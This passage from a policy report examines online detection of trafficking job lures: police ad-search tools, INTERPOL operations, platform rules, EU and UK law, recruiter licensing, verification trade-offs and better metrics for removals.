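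The comparison is closer for people without papers. Shah writes that most massage parlour workers are there voluntarily, and that migrants with little English or no work permit often see the parlours as the best of very few options. The job-ad classifier described earlier flagged 60% of massage jobs. If job sites acted on every flag, honest parlours would lose applicants along with the bad ones. Workers would probably depend more on brokers, some of whom already charge them for help getting a visa. That would increase the risk of debt bondage, a common means of trafficking.

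Sex workers reported a similar shift after 2018. Some told Blunt and Wolf that they had gone back to working under a pimp because they could no longer find clients alone. Open job ads, like Backpage ads, let people find work without a middleman. Where agents charge high fees for jobs abroad, a free job group on social media may be a poor applicant's only way to reach an employer directly, even if it is full of lures.

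Removal may also push job offers into private chat groups, where nobody can check the company or warn the applicants. After the closures, ads for sex moved to foreign sites that answer fewer police requests. It is uncertain how many job offers would move, because a recruiter who needs hundreds of replies loses more by leaving a public site than a sex worker did by changing sites. If recruiters therefore stay on public sites, careful removal would do less harm than the closures did.

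The greatest danger would be a law that made job sites liable for trafficking without telling them what care they must take. The cheapest response for a site would be to drop whole categories, such as live-in domestic work or massage, as Craigslist dropped its personal ads. Unlike the large agencies, a family looking for a carer for a grandmother could not afford to prove its identity.

According to De Vries and Cockbain, the US State Department ranks countries partly by how many victims they identify and how many people they prosecute, and low-ranked countries are more likely to pass new anti-trafficking laws. A job site that reports the number of ads it has removed would have a similar incentive to remove more, and its report would not show how many of those ads were honest. De Vries and Cockbain also argue that governments play a part in trafficking, for instance through strict migration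 rules that leave workers with few legal ways to take a job. Removing ads does not change those rules, and De Vries and Cockbain argue that treating trafficking mainly as organised crime draws attention away from the part governments play.

Storing job posts could also harm applicants who leave their phone numbers in the comments. An archive built to link recruiters would record thousands of people who want to leave their country, and immigration authorities might want to see it. A system could avoid this by keeping the recruiter's details and deleting the comments.

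Job sites could fairly easily measure the harm to employers and applicants. They know which ads they restored after an appeal, and they could ask the employers how long each ad was offline, whether they filled the job, and whom they hired. Before using a list of warning signs, they could also ask migrant workers' groups which of the signs appear in ads for jobs that turned out well.

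## Did police use the tools, and did cases follow?

Several hundred police forces and other agencies have used software that searches escort ads, and prosecutors have won cases with its help. Because the published totals come from developers and their partners, they do not show how many victims the software found that police would otherwise have missed. International online police operations against job lures have produced hundreds of leads, but INTERPOL has announced no arrests from them.

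### How far the tools spread

DIG (Domain-specific Insight Graph), a search system from the Memex programme, held more than 100 million ads. In 2017 Hundman and colleagues reported that more than 200 American law-enforcement agencies used it. *Improving Reliability of Human Trafficking Alerts in Airports* (2025) repeats the figure as if it were current, although other organisations had since taken over the tools. The Memex teams passed most of them to the New York District Attorney. In 2018 Uncharted took over the collection of ads and built it into TellFinder, according to Lugo-Graulich. Uncharted then ran TellFinder for more than five years without charging investigators.

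The other two tools also have new figures. Jones (2025), chief executive of Traffic Jam's developer, Marinus Analytics, described the tool's reach to a US House subcommittee in *Testimony of Cara Jones*. Thorn (2024) announced that it was handing Spotlight to a separate organisation under Kristin Boorse, who had overseen the tool at Thorn. *AI puts Spotlight on victim identification* (Runyon, 2025) reports Spotlight's latest figures. The TellFinder figures below come from Uncharted (2019).

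| Tool | Users | Year | Results the developer cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIG | More than 200 US agencies | 2017 | At least three prosecutions and more than 25 victims rescued, together with other Memex tools |
| TellFinder | More than 200 agencies worldwide | 2019 | Charges against six people in Oregon |
| Traffic Jam | More than 200 agencies on three continents | 2025 | 734 missing young people found in sex ads in two years |
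| Spotlight | More than 8,000 people in the US and Canada | 2025 | Help in identifying over 26,000 victims since 2014 |

These numbers can't be added together, because one force can use several tools and Spotlight's figure is for people, not agencies. The United States has about 18,000 law-enforcement agencies, so 200 is roughly 1% of them. That understates the tools' reach, since some users are large federal bodies, such as the Department of Homeland Security, where analysts in 30 field offices use Traffic Jam. Spotlight's daily users report that it saves them 60% of their time, but the 8,000 may include officers who have an account and rarely log in.

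Information about Europe is vaguer. For its 2022 survey, *Online and technology-facilitated trafficking in human beings*, the Council of Europe asked governments how their police find trafficking online. Forty states answered, according to the Council of Europe's *GRETA calls on stepping up efforts to combat child trafficking*. Some police forces used programs that copy ads from adult sites in bulk, while a few countries acted only on reports. In other countries, privacy law limited the use of such programs. The survey's summary does not include the number of forces in each group. Marinus has since introduced a tool called STAR for British police, which links ads, scores their risk and ranks the resulting networks. Jones did not report how many forces use it or what they have found.

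### What the victim totals count

Earlier totals for Spotlight came from a survey of its users. *The Spotlight Tool; A Force for Change*, by Dressember, a charity that worked with Thorn, reports that the tool helped in more than 25,000 cases in 2019. It also reports that the tool helped identify nearly 5,500 child victims and nearly 6,500 traffickers. The charity considered these numbers the low end because just over 20% of users had answered. This would be right if the other users had successes too, but officers with a success to report may be more likely to answer, and two officers on one case can both report the same child. The totals also include victims whom police would have found anyway, perhaps some weeks later.

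Marinus counted its 734 victims differently, by comparing 60,000 missing-person records with photos in sex ads. It found matches for 1.2% of the records, all for people aged 13 to 25. A match for a 15-year-old is about as strong as evidence from an ad can be, because a child's consent is not at issue, but a 24-year-old may have left home and chosen the work. Jones described all 734 as victims without separating the children from the adults or saying how many of them police had since found in person.

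Face matching on this scale also produces errors. If the ads showed a million different faces, comparing each with 60,000 missing people would take 60 billion comparisons, and a program that wrongly matched one pair in a billion would produce 60 false matches. Staff at Marinus check the program's conclusions so that investigators do not pursue the wrong person, according to The Star's *How a US startup is using AI to stop human trafficking* (2025).

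The same article shows that the old warning signs are still in use. Jones opened a random sex ad for the reporter and found three red flags: "new in the area", "exotic Latina" and availability around the clock. In the JRSA study of closed cases, mentioning ethnicity raised the odds of trafficking, but travel phrases and round-the-clock availability lowered them. Multiplying the three odds ratios (6.5 × 0.29 × 0.08) gives 0.15, so the odds for an ad with all three signs would be about 85% lower than for an ad with none. These estimates are uncertain, but they had been public for three years by then. Jones's next step would have been to check the woman's face against missing-person records, which is a much better test.

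Court cases are stronger evidence than user surveys, although developers choose which ones to publicise. A man in San Francisco was sentenced to 97 years to life for trafficking, and the city's District Attorney publicly credited the Memex tools with helping in the case. In England, eight members of a Romanian trafficking operation were convicted after investigators used TellFinder to connect details in pictures from different towns. According to Donahue (2021), in *TellFinder Image Search Shows the Missing Link in UK Trafficking Trial*, the investigators had already narrowed in on a suspect but needed evidence that he belonged to a network.

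Two developers may be claiming the same success in Oregon. Jones described a 2019 case in which federal agents brought 28 victims to safety and the indictment listed 30,000 customer bookings. The charges linked to Uncharted, against six people, also came from a federal grand jury in Oregon, in January 2019. If this is one case, both companies may deserve some credit, since investigators can use more than one tool, but the same victims would appear in both companies' results.

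Checking such results independently requires police files, which are hard to get. The JRSA team also approached agencies in six more states and another Californian county, without success. Some cited privacy law and others had no staff to spare. Researchers also need records of unsuccessful leads. Greg DeAngelo, who supplied the study's massage ads, spent two years collecting phone numbers linked to more than 41,000 confirmed trafficking victims, but for each of the three states the JRSA team drew on, he had only one or two ads from cases without trafficking. Researchers can use such records to test whether a tool finds known victims, but not to measure how many other people it leads police to.

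A police force could run a fair test by giving the software to half of its units a year before the rest. It would then compare how many victims each half found and how many people each half investigated without finding evidence of trafficking.

### Stings and tips

Stings on sex buyers typically found few victims for the number of ads officers searched, and some agencies gave up this labour-intensive method. Police Chief Magazine's *Debunking Conventional Wisdom* suggests unreliable warning signs may be the reason.

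The rarity of trafficking may be another reason. If 5.5% of escort ads involve trafficking, as in the 2015 estimate, an officer who picked ads at random would have to investigate about 18 to find one that did. Relying on misleading signs would raise that number. Police can avoid having to choose among ads by posting decoy ads to attract buyers, but these do not lead straight to victims either. The 14-state operation described earlier arrested about 11 buyers for every person it found to offer help to.

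Stings sometimes lead to trafficking cases. Among the closed cases that Lugo-Graulich's team collected, proactive stings were the most common starting point in California and Texas. In Georgia, most cases began with a referral, for example from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or the state's family services. These cases cannot show how often stings fail, because a sting that found nothing was unlikely to produce a case.

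### What officers wanted from the software

In the cases that developers describe in detail, officers mostly used the software to search for people or things they already knew about. Colin Ward, a British detective, told The Star that he had missed a lot when he relied on unstructured Google searches. With Traffic Jam, police found the people advertising a 14-year-old girl, and they found a kidnapped woman whose face was covered with tape because the software recognised a tattoo on her neck. Ward now works for Marinus, so he is not a neutral witness, but his examples fit the English trial.

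The other main use is to build a case from old ads. Boorse told Runyon that officers who sifted ads by hand had found it nearly impossible to tell whether a victim had moved across state lines. Prosecutors in New York and California have used saved ads as exhibits. Jones argues that such records can support a victim's testimony, so that the case does not depend entirely on a frightened child's testimony.

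An ad may not show who controlled the victim. In Vanessa Bouché's 2015 survey of victims, which Lugo-Graulich cites, the trafficker alone posted the ads in 56% of cases, the victim alone in 18%, and both in 17%. Bouché's 2018 study found that traffickers and victims split the work about evenly and that most victims talked to the buyers themselves. A search for the phone number in an ad may therefore lead to the victim's own phone. Linked ads have a similar limit, because many of the networks in the JRSA files included both trafficked women and sex workers, and the team could not tell them apart.

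Officers trusted some outputs less than others. Those who advised the Memex teams asked for specific clues rather than a single risk score. Authorities in the Council of Europe survey warned against relying too much on lists of red flags. Even the British list, written specifically for adult sites, had clear limits, and the advice was to combine it with human judgement and analysis of the connections between people. Ward valued the data for its power to "back up a hunch", a modest role that still requires the officer to form the suspicion first.

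These views come from groups that were small or had a stake in the tools. The JRSA focus group included 11 police officers and prosecutors, and the Memex teams were reporting on their own users. Both sources probably leave out officers who tried one of the tools and stopped using it.

### Why job lures are harder to investigate

An escort ad usually names the city where the person is, so the local police can look for her there. A job lure names a place that the victim has not reached yet, often in another country, and the recruiter may be in a third. The evidence is then spread out:

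| Evidence | Where it probably is | What slows police down |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's account of the offer | Home country | Many applicants learn that the offer was false only after they have left |
| Records of the account that posted the ad | The platform's country | Slow replies, and internet addresses that companies soon delete |
| The conversation with the recruiter | The two phones | Encryption |
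| The workplace | Destination country | Foreign police have to act, and legal requests take a long time |

Governments in the Council of Europe survey rated such obstacles from 0 to 100. The worst problem for investigators was encryption, at 80, ahead of the volume of data, at 71. The worst for prosecutors was getting evidence from other countries, at just over 50. Extradition scored only 28, and deciding which country has jurisdiction only 16, so governments seem to find it easier to agree on who should prosecute than to get that prosecutor the evidence. They found requests outside the EU's legal framework especially slow and unpredictable. A Nepali prosecutor may find it even harder to get evidence from a compound in Cambodia.

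Labour trafficking probably also gets less police attention than sexual exploitation, though the evidence is indirect. All four tools in the table were built around ads for sex. In Europe, police used their bulk copying programs particularly on adult sites. The Council of Europe notes that countries often neglect co-operation between labour inspectorates. The JRSA study left out recruitment ads. *Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online* points out that most existing software looks for victims after recruitment and that laws on online trafficking usually target sex trafficking. An officer with a recruiter's phone number may therefore have no archive of job ads to search, even though the same search works well for escort ads.

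Face matching carries over least well to job lures, which don't show the victim's face. The recruiter's picture may be stolen or AI-generated, and a generated face won't match anyone in a police database.

### What online police operations found

The most direct attempt to trace victims of false job offers online took place in Lyon from 19 to 22 November 2024. INTERPOL and the OSCE brought together officers from nine countries to investigate the trafficking of people from Latin America, whom recruiters lure with these offers and then exploit in Europe, mainly through prostitution (INTERPOL, 2024). The officers identified 68 potential victims, 146 potential exploiters, recruiters and facilitators, 365 usernames and 162 web addresses.

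In most of INTERPOL's examples, officers started from sex ads and worked back towards the recruiters. Irish and Brazilian police noticed many Brazilian women on Irish adult sites, suspected that one person was behind the accounts, and identified a possible recruiter with links to organised crime. Dutch and Venezuelan officers ran the faces of women from escort ads through INTERPOL's databases and found one match, to a notice seeking information about a person in connection with a criminal investigation. Spanish and Colombian police investigated the trafficking of women who were forced into prostitution in Spain and had to pay 12,000 euros to clear their debt.

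This method depends on a second ad at the destination. Farms and scam compounds don't post one, so police would have to start from the job offer or from somebody who got out. The officers did find one link on the recruiting side, a British domestic services website closely connected to a page with sexually explicit content.

INTERPOL has held two more of these events:

- In October 2025, 15 officers from ten countries looked for migrant smugglers, who are paid to get people across borders illegally. This is a different crime from trafficking. INTERPOL's *Hundreds of leads uncovered in coordinated push against cyber-enabled migrant smuggling* (2025) lists 79 potential smugglers and facilitators, and 81 phone numbers registered in 29 countries.
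- In May 2026, the officers who found 34 suspicious cases on subscription sites also identified 18 suspect profiles. In the scheme they were looking for, recruiters pose as a modelling agency, take over the victim's account and keep most of her earnings. The officers also found fake profiles made with AI.

INTERPOL reported the number of leads after each of the three events, but no arrests. It presented the leads as a starting point for investigations, which can take years, so the lack of arrests by the end of each event means little. But in its later announcements, INTERPOL did not report what became of the 68 potential victims from 2024.

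The choice of countries also matters. Four of the nine countries that took part in 2024 were in Latin America, so officers could pass a name straight to a colleague from the victim's home country. All seven countries that took part in May 2026 were European, although INTERPOL found many ads with South American women. The officers would have had to send a request abroad to reach recruiters in South America. INTERPOL named the division of powers between countries as an obstacle.

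### Arrests on the ground

Operations that combine intelligence with physical checks have led to more arrests than the online events. In June 2026, police and border officers from 59 countries spent five days checking airports, border crossings and known trafficking sites. They identified 2,070 victims and arrested 1,024 people, 334 of them for trafficking, according to INTERPOL's *Over 1,000 arrested in global crackdown on human trafficking networks* (2026). This operation was far larger, so the totals do not show which method works better.

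About a fifth of those victims came from a single case, in which Brazil's federal police broke up a network that had sent people to Cambodia and forced them to commit online fraud. Police identified 83 Brazilian and 323 foreign victims. INTERPOL's *Global human trafficking operation detects 1,194 potential victims, arrests 158 suspects* describes an earlier case in which Brazilian police dismantled a ring that used fake job ads to send people to Myanmar for sexual exploitation. An INTERPOL notice on one victim in South-East Asia let police monitor her safety, and she was later rescued.

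These cases show that police in a recruiting country can act against a network whose victims are on another continent. INTERPOL does not explain how the Brazilian police found either group, so the cases are not evidence for or against ad-detection software.

### Warnings without police

The African anti-trafficking organisation that checks job offers by hand has no police partners in the country where it does this work. It can warn applicants but cannot get a recruiter detained, so the recruiter can post the offer again. Working alone also puts its staff at risk and cuts them off from police information.

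The work is also slow. The researcher read the job groups for about 12 hours a day and passed 40 suspicious posts to the project manager in two months, which is about 18 hours per post if the researcher worked every day. The INTERPOL event in May 2026 took less time per suspicious case, and its officers could open an investigation at the end.

The organisation's director, who also oversees work in 15 other African countries, gave two reasons why some governments co-operate and others do not. One is a country's trafficking laws, many of which do not encourage such partnerships. The other is American aid, which depends partly on the US State Department's ranking. A small country that works with charities can rise in the ranking quickly, while a large one has less to gain. Aims differ too, since most African governments concentrate on prosecuting traffickers, whereas the organisation wants to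 stop people from leaving. Earlier research that the study cites also blames corruption in law enforcement, which would be a reason for a charity to be careful about sharing its files.

Love Justice International, another charity, has contributed to arrests by working with police. Its staff interview travellers along routes that traffickers are likely to use, with the help of a program that estimates risk. They guide people at high risk to safety or refer them to the police. *Improving Reliability of Human Trafficking Alerts in Airports* reports that this work led to more than 30,000 interceptions and over 1,100 arrests, or about 27 interceptions for each arrest. Staff intercept people whose journeys they judge to be dangerous, so the 30,000 are not confirmed victims, and some may have been on their way to real jobs.

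## Who can stop a fraudulent job offer, and how?

Nobody sees a fraudulent job offer from beginning to end. The site hosting the offer has the best chance of stopping it before anyone replies, because the site knows which account posted it and can hold it back. In countries that license recruiters, the labour ministry can tell the site which agencies are licensed. Once a job-seeker has moved to a private chat, outsiders can do little until somebody reports a crime.

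### AI developers

An AI developer may see a lure before anyone else, when someone asks its model to write one. Its staff can see the request, the account that made it and the account's other requests, but not where the ad appears or who answers it. They can have the model refuse, close the account, or pass the details on.

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly responded by closing accounts and publishing selected cases. A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to the Cambodian scam centres that wrote job ads aimed at India. WhatsApp could see how the centres' accounts behaved towards strangers, and OpenAI could see what the centres had asked its model to write.

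Refusing to write job ads is a poor way for an AI model to stop traffickers, because a trafficker's request for a housekeeping ad reads like an honest agency's. If one such request in 1,000 came from a trafficker, a model that refused them all would turn away 999 honest users, and the trafficker could still write the ad by hand or use a free model. AI companies can learn more from an account's history than from any single ad, for example when a user asks for job ads in six languages and also for investment fraud scripts. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they ban honest recruiters.

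Developers can also help the people who receive offers. A job-seeker can paste an offer into a chatbot and ask whether it looks genuine, and a model with web access could look up the company and ask the job-seeker what kind of visa the recruiter has promised. It is unclear how reliable that advice would be. Zhou and colleagues tested four models, but they scored the answers against shared phone numbers, not against whether the job existed.

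### Social networks and job boards

A site can see an account's age, its other posts, the complaints about it and often who replied. The longest public record of what a site did with this information is about Facebook and domestic work.

In 2019, after the BBC reported that people were illegally buying and selling women as domestic workers on Facebook and Instagram, Apple threatened to remove both apps from its App Store. Facebook already knew about the problem, according to 700WLW (2021), an American radio station that summarised internal documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. After the threat, Facebook's engineers found and removed more than 1,000 accounts. A week later Facebook told Apple what it was doing, and Apple dropped the threat.

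The removals did not solve the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Apple threatened to ban Facebook over concerns it facilitated buying, trading maids* (2021) reports that Facebook acknowledged internally that it was "under-enforcing on confirmed abusive activity". Two years after Apple's threat, a search for the Arabic word for maids still brought up accounts with posed photographs of Africans and South Asians, with their ages and prices. Those accounts resembled escort ads more than recruitment lures, because they offered a worker to customers. They were also easy to find, so the failure had little to do with detection.

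Meta, Facebook's owner, now restricts paid ads more strictly than ordinary posts. Paid ads may not recruit domestic helpers for private homes, according to Meta's *Human Exploitation*. The ban applies without evidence against the advertiser, so it also excludes honest families and agencies. In ordinary posts, Meta prohibits labour exploitation, domestic servitude and forced criminal activity, but allows users to condemn or warn about them. Meta may also remove job offers in places with a high risk of labour exploitation if police, a local non-governmental organisation or another trusted partner confirms the problem.

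The looser rule matters more for the lures in the African field study, which appeared in job groups, not paid ads. Outside confirmation protects honest employers from a program's mistakes, but dozens of people may answer a post before a charity can call the company.

Critics have continued to find bad offers. In October 2023, Meta (2023) answered complaints about dehumanising ads for domestic workers in the United Arab Emirates by pointing to a year-long policy review that consulted more than 20 organisations. Five months later, Meta (2024) responded to an article in The Times about agencies that allegedly used Facebook to charge migrants three times the cost of a visa for non-existent care jobs in Britain. The company has also said that it invests in technology to find exploitation proactively and works with trusted safety partners who help identify and review accounts. A document published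 by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes scammers using Facebook, Instagram and Tinder to offer well-paid jobs abroad. Hundreds of Taiwanese have fallen victim to such schemes.

Other sites rely more on their users to spot fraud. LinkedIn and Indeed encourage people to report suspicious jobs, while smaller job boards often have no formal moderation, according to Zhou and colleagues. A recruiter who loses an account on a large site can move to one of these boards, though the ads will probably reach fewer people.

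### What European and British law requires

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site is not liable for a user's illegal job offer if it does not know about the offer and removes it promptly after finding out. Sites do not have to monitor everything users post, but they must let anyone report illegal content, act on the reports and give reasons to a user whose post they remove. If a site suspects a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety, it must inform the police. The Act's preamble gives trafficking as an example of such a crime.

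An employer whose ad is removed has at least six months to complain to the platform. The platform must not decide the complaint by software alone, and the employer can then go to an independent dispute body. Platforms run by firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than 10 million euros are generally exempt from having to provide this complaints system, so an employer may have the weakest right of appeal on the small job boards that check ads least.

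The UK's Online Safety Act goes further than EU law. Its duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and trafficking is among its priority offences. Sites must take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering such content, limit how long it stays up and remove it swiftly once they know of it. *Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online* draws the same contrast between an EU law that relies on flagged content and British and Australian laws under which platforms are expected to look for it.

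To treat an ad as illegal under the Online Safety Act, a British site must have reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the state of mind. In England and Wales, trafficking means arranging or facilitating someone's travel with a view to their exploitation. An ad for an invented farm is evidence of a lie, but weak evidence of what awaits the worker. Fraud is also a priority offence, and the lie is most of what a site needs to infer it. Sites will probably find it easier to remove a lure as fraud than as trafficking, and their published trafficking figures may be too low as a result.

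These laws give little protection to a job-seeker in Nairobi. Kenya has had a cybercrime law since 2018, but according to the field study, only a few African countries have laws on online harm.

The policy brief from GRETA and the Baltic Sea states' task force creates no legal duties. It recommends six principles for anyone who uses AI against trafficking: take responsibility for what the system does, be able to explain its results, treat people fairly, keep a human in charge, protect personal data and meet the standards of their profession. In its announcement, the Council of Europe also warns of biased results, breaches of privacy and too much trust in a program's conclusions. About 20 people from governments, charities, companies and universities discussed these dilemmas in a 90-minute workshop at the conference that led to the brief, according to the Council of Europe's *Ethical Use of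 Artificial Intelligence in Combating Trafficking in Human Beings* (2025).

For a job site, human oversight would mean that a person checks an ad before the site removes it. Explainability would mean telling the employer which claim the site doubted. For example, the message "we could not find your company in the register" shows a hotel manager what to correct, unlike "your ad broke our rules".

### Messaging services

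WhatsApp and similar services cannot read end-to-end encrypted chats, but they can see when a number joined and detect one that messages hundreds of strangers. When a user reports a chat, the service receives some of the latest messages. It can then close the account, warn the people the account contacted or alert another company.

Meta announced in August 2025 that WhatsApp had banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of that year. That figure covers every kind of fraud, and Meta did not publish how many of the accounts were used to recruit workers. Meta also introduced a notice that appears when an unknown contact adds someone to a group, with details about the group and a way to leave.

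Banning a scam centre's account can also affect a trafficked person whom guards force to use it. WhatsApp should keep the account's records for the police, because the records may help locate the compound. British law covers private messaging services too, but the regulator cannot use its codes of practice to ask them to run detection software on private messages.

### Labour ministries that license recruiters

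A ministry that licenses agencies can determine whether a recruiter has a licence much faster than a job site can. In November 2023, the Philippines' Department of Migrant Workers shut down an agency in Pasay City that had recruited people for Poland and Canada without a licence. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Philippines* reports that the agency charged 280,000 to 500,000 pesos per applicant and allegedly advertised on Facebook. The ministry did not need to prove what would have happened to anyone in Poland, whereas the prosecutor in the Austrian carer's case gave up because he could not prove the agent's intent.

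The same ministry works with Facebook and TikTok to take down posts. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with TikTok on stricter monitoring and the removal of suspicious overseas job offers (The SUN Hong Kong, *TikTok partners with DMW against online job scams*, 2025). TikTok contributes its #ThinkTwice campaign, which teaches users to question what they see online. The work has grown quickly, judging by published totals from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre for January 2025 and the Daily Tribune (2026) for May 2026.

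| Platform | Posts removed, as reported in January 2025 | As reported in May 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 50,220 | 146,871 | 96,651 |
| TikTok | 21,433 | 57,557 | 36,124 |

The later totals start in 2020. If the earlier totals do too, the platforms removed about 1,200 posts a month until the end of 2024 and almost 8,000 a month after that. Recruiters may have posted more, perhaps with the help of AI, or the ministry may have searched harder. Facebook's total grew slightly faster than TikTok's, so the new agreement with TikTok does not seem to explain the rise.

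The ministry has given no figure for posts removed by mistake. It counted "suspicious" posts in January 2025 but "illegal recruitment-related" posts in the later report. Nobody can calculate its error rate without knowing how many of the suspicious posts turned out to be illegal. Because it has licence records, the ministry should make fewer errors than a classifier, at least for agencies. But a licence doesn't show how an agency treats people. GRETA has urged Belarus to supervise recruitment agencies more strictly and to train labour inspectors, and a ministry that vouches for agencies to job sites needs to do both.

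### Police and banks

Unlike websites, police can demand records, seize phones and ask colleagues abroad to visit an address. UNODC counted 24% more trafficking convictions worldwide in 2024 than in 2022 and attributes the rise to better detection and prosecution, according to Global Issues. Part of the rise could also be due to courts catching up after the pandemic.

GRETA praised the British authorities for using web crawlers to detect trafficking, according to the Council of Europe's *Human trafficking in the UK*. The authorities received 17,390 referrals of possible victims in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 12,687 in all of 2021. These figures do not show how many referrals began with a crawler, and some of the people referred will turn out not to have been trafficked.

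Banks can help when the text of a job ad no longer gives signs of fraud. The Fuller Project's *AI is transforming the fight against trafficking* describes how Santander's software flagged a 34-year-old customer who made regular payments to budget airlines and other companies. The payments seemed unremarkable on their own, but they led to the discovery of a trafficking network. A bank could also look for the reverse pattern, in which dozens of strangers pay similar "processing fees" into one private account. It would need to be careful, because a travel agent's account looks similar, and some advocates already worry about such tools.

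ICAT (2026), a group that coordinates the anti-trafficking work of UN agencies, called in July for governments to work with platforms, telephone companies, banks, recruiters and transport firms to detect deceptive recruitment, preserve digital evidence, report suspicious activity and help identify victims. It also wants police to concentrate on those who organise and profit from trafficking instead of lower-level actors. In a scam compound, those lower-level actors would include many of the people typing the messages.

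### The job-seeker

Of the people who could stop a fraudulent job offer, only the applicant sees the private conversation with the recruiter. IOM's question about the visa is useful because a chatbot's fluent English does not help the recruiter answer it. An applicant who learns that they will travel as a tourist to take up a job has a strong reason not to go, whatever the ad looked like.

IOM, the Bali Process support office and Freedom Collaborative, a network of anti-trafficking organisations, launched a campaign in July 2026 to explain such tactics. Freedom Collaborative's *A new campaign highlights the hidden trafficking risks of overseas job offers* describes the campaign as informed by survivors of scam centres. The campaign covers personal referrals as well as online ads, so it may reach people whom ad filters cannot protect.

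Advice may not stop somebody who needs work from accepting a risky offer, like the carer who went to Austria despite her doubtful contract. A warning is more likely to be heeded if it comes with an alternative, such as a list of licensed agencies hiring for the same country.

### Four responses

A site that doubts an ad can warn readers, hold the ad until it verifies the employer, remove the ad, or refer it to the police. Each response needs a different kind of evidence, and a warning can rest on a much weaker suspicion than a removal.

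| Response | Evidence that should be enough | Route of appeal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn readers | One doubt that the site can name, such as no register entry | The employer sends proof and the site drops the warning | People in need may ignore it |
| Hold until verified | A program's flag, or a type of job with known risks | A person reviews the documents and any refusal | Delays honest hiring |
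| Remove | Proof that an important claim is false: the named company denies the vacancy, or the agency lacks a required licence | Complaint to the site, then in the EU to a dispute body | The recruiter can post again |
| Refer to police | Signs of exploitation or danger: a victim's account, a link to a known case, a child | Usually none, since the recruiter does not know | An honest employer may end up in a police file |

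When a program flags a job ad, the best response is for the site to hold the ad and ask the employer for proof that the job is real. The flag only has to be accurate enough to justify asking, because the employer's answer provides the evidence that the ad lacks. A real restaurant can confirm its address in a day, but a recruiter who has invented one has to forge papers or give up. A hold harms an honest employer much less than a removal, provided that a person checks the documents quickly, since a two-week hold is in effect a removal.

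A site that removes a fraudulent ad carelessly may lose the ad, the account's history and the list of people who replied, who are the ones in danger. The site should save a copy of all this first and then write to everyone who replied, because some of them will already be in a private chat with the recruiter. A short, true message such as "The company named in this ad has told us that it is not hiring" is useful even if the applicant never learns what the recruiter wanted.

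A referral to police should include evidence beyond a classifier's score, such as the recruiter's phone number, the applicants' statements and the payment details. An officer can start an investigation with 20 such referrals a year, but will stop reading if sent 10,000 flagged ads. The site also has to separate scams from trafficking as far as it can, because a fraud unit or the bank may be a better place to send an offer that only asks for money.

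### Should every recruiter have to prove who they are?

Checking every recruiter has an advantage over reading ads because better writing does not help a lure pass. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires something similar for sellers. Marketplaces where consumers buy from traders must collect each trader's name, address, identity document, payment account and register number, and must make an effort to check them. The rule does not cover ordinary job ads, since employers are not selling to consumers, but it shows that large sites can handle such checks.

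The case against the check is that some honest employers would fail it. A family looking for a carer has no register number, and a small builder may not have his papers in order even though he pays his workers every Friday. In an invented example, a million ads include 1,000 lures, and 80% of lures and 5% of honest ads fail the check or never complete it. The example uses the same classifier as the earlier one, which caught 94% of lures and wrongly flagged 9,490 honest ads.

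| Who has to prove their identity | Lures stopped | Honest ads lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 800 | about 50,000 |
| Only those whose ads the classifier flags | 752 | about 475 |
| The same, if AI rewriting halves the share of lures it catches | 376 | about 475 |
| Everyone who offers a job abroad (5% of ads, with 80% of the lures) | 640 | about 2,460 |

With a good classifier, checking everyone would stop 48 more lures than checking only flagged ads, but would lose about 1,000 honest ads for each extra lure stopped. If AI rewriting halved the number of lures the classifier catches, checking everyone would stop 424 more and lose about 117 honest ads for each. The case for checking everyone therefore gets stronger as the wording of ads becomes less informative. The second and third rows also somewhat overstate the classifier's benefit, because the small employers it tends to flag are probably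 the ones who find it hardest to produce documents.

Checking everyone who offers work abroad looks like the best compromise in the table. It doesn't depend on the wording of the offer, and in a country like the Philippines the ministry already has the list of licensed agencies. But the 5% and 80% figures are guesses, and the rule would miss lures for jobs at home, such as the nightclub job in Jamaica. In 2024, 58% of detected trafficking victims worldwide were trafficked within their own country, according to Global Issues.

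Verification can also fail in ways that the table leaves out:

- A trafficker can register a real company. The Romanian agencies that sent people to pick garlic existed; it was the foreign employers who did not. A site has to check the workplace as well as the agent.
- A recruiter can borrow a well-known name. Documents can be forged, perhaps with AI, so the site should contact the company through the details in the official register, as the African charity's staff do.
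- A badge can make a bad employer look safe. "We confirmed that this company exists" is more honest than "verified job".
- The site collects identity documents that others may want. Many sex workers distrusted Eros for this reason, and migrant employers may feel the same about a job site.

Families hiring household workers could face simpler checks. A site might confirm a household's phone number and address, hide the ad from users abroad and tell applicants that nobody has inspected the home. Meta's ban on paid ads for domestic helpers avoids the work of checking advertisers, but families and housekeepers are left to meet through ordinary posts, which have weaker safeguards.

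### What to count besides removals

The number of ads a site removes measures how busy the site is. It rises when recruiters repost the same ad or when a program removes more ads by mistake. Four other figures would be more informative.

| Measure | What counts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed lures | Ads that somebody outside the program has shown to be false, with proven trafficking listed separately from scams | Reviewers who only agree with one another |
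| Applicants warned in time | People whom a warning reached before they paid, gave up documents or travelled | Messages sent, when nobody checks who read them |
| Wrong removals reversed | Share of wrongly removed ads that went back up, and the hours they were offline | Counting appeals only, since many employers never appeal |
| Victims assisted | People who received housing, legal help, new papers or help with debts | Counting everyone whom police stopped or interviewed |

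A high reversal rate could mean that the appeals work, or that the site removes too many honest ads. To tell the difference, the site would have somebody recheck a random sample of removed ads, whether or not the employer complained. With a sample of 400, it could estimate the share of mistaken removals to within about five percentage points.

The number of victims assisted is the slowest figure to collect and the one sites control least. According to Global Issues, people who get out of scam centres often return home with debts, missing documents and a fear of prosecution. GRETA has urged Luxembourg to make sure that help for victims does not depend on a criminal case, and the count should not depend on one either. It should include, for example, a woman who got her passport back with a charity's help, even if no prosecutor opened a file.

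### A fair trial of a detection system

None of the classifiers described so far has been through a trial that measured these things. A job site and a charity could run one together, roughly as follows:

1. They choose one route, such as ads in Kenya for jobs in the Gulf and South-East Asia, and publish the four measures before they start.
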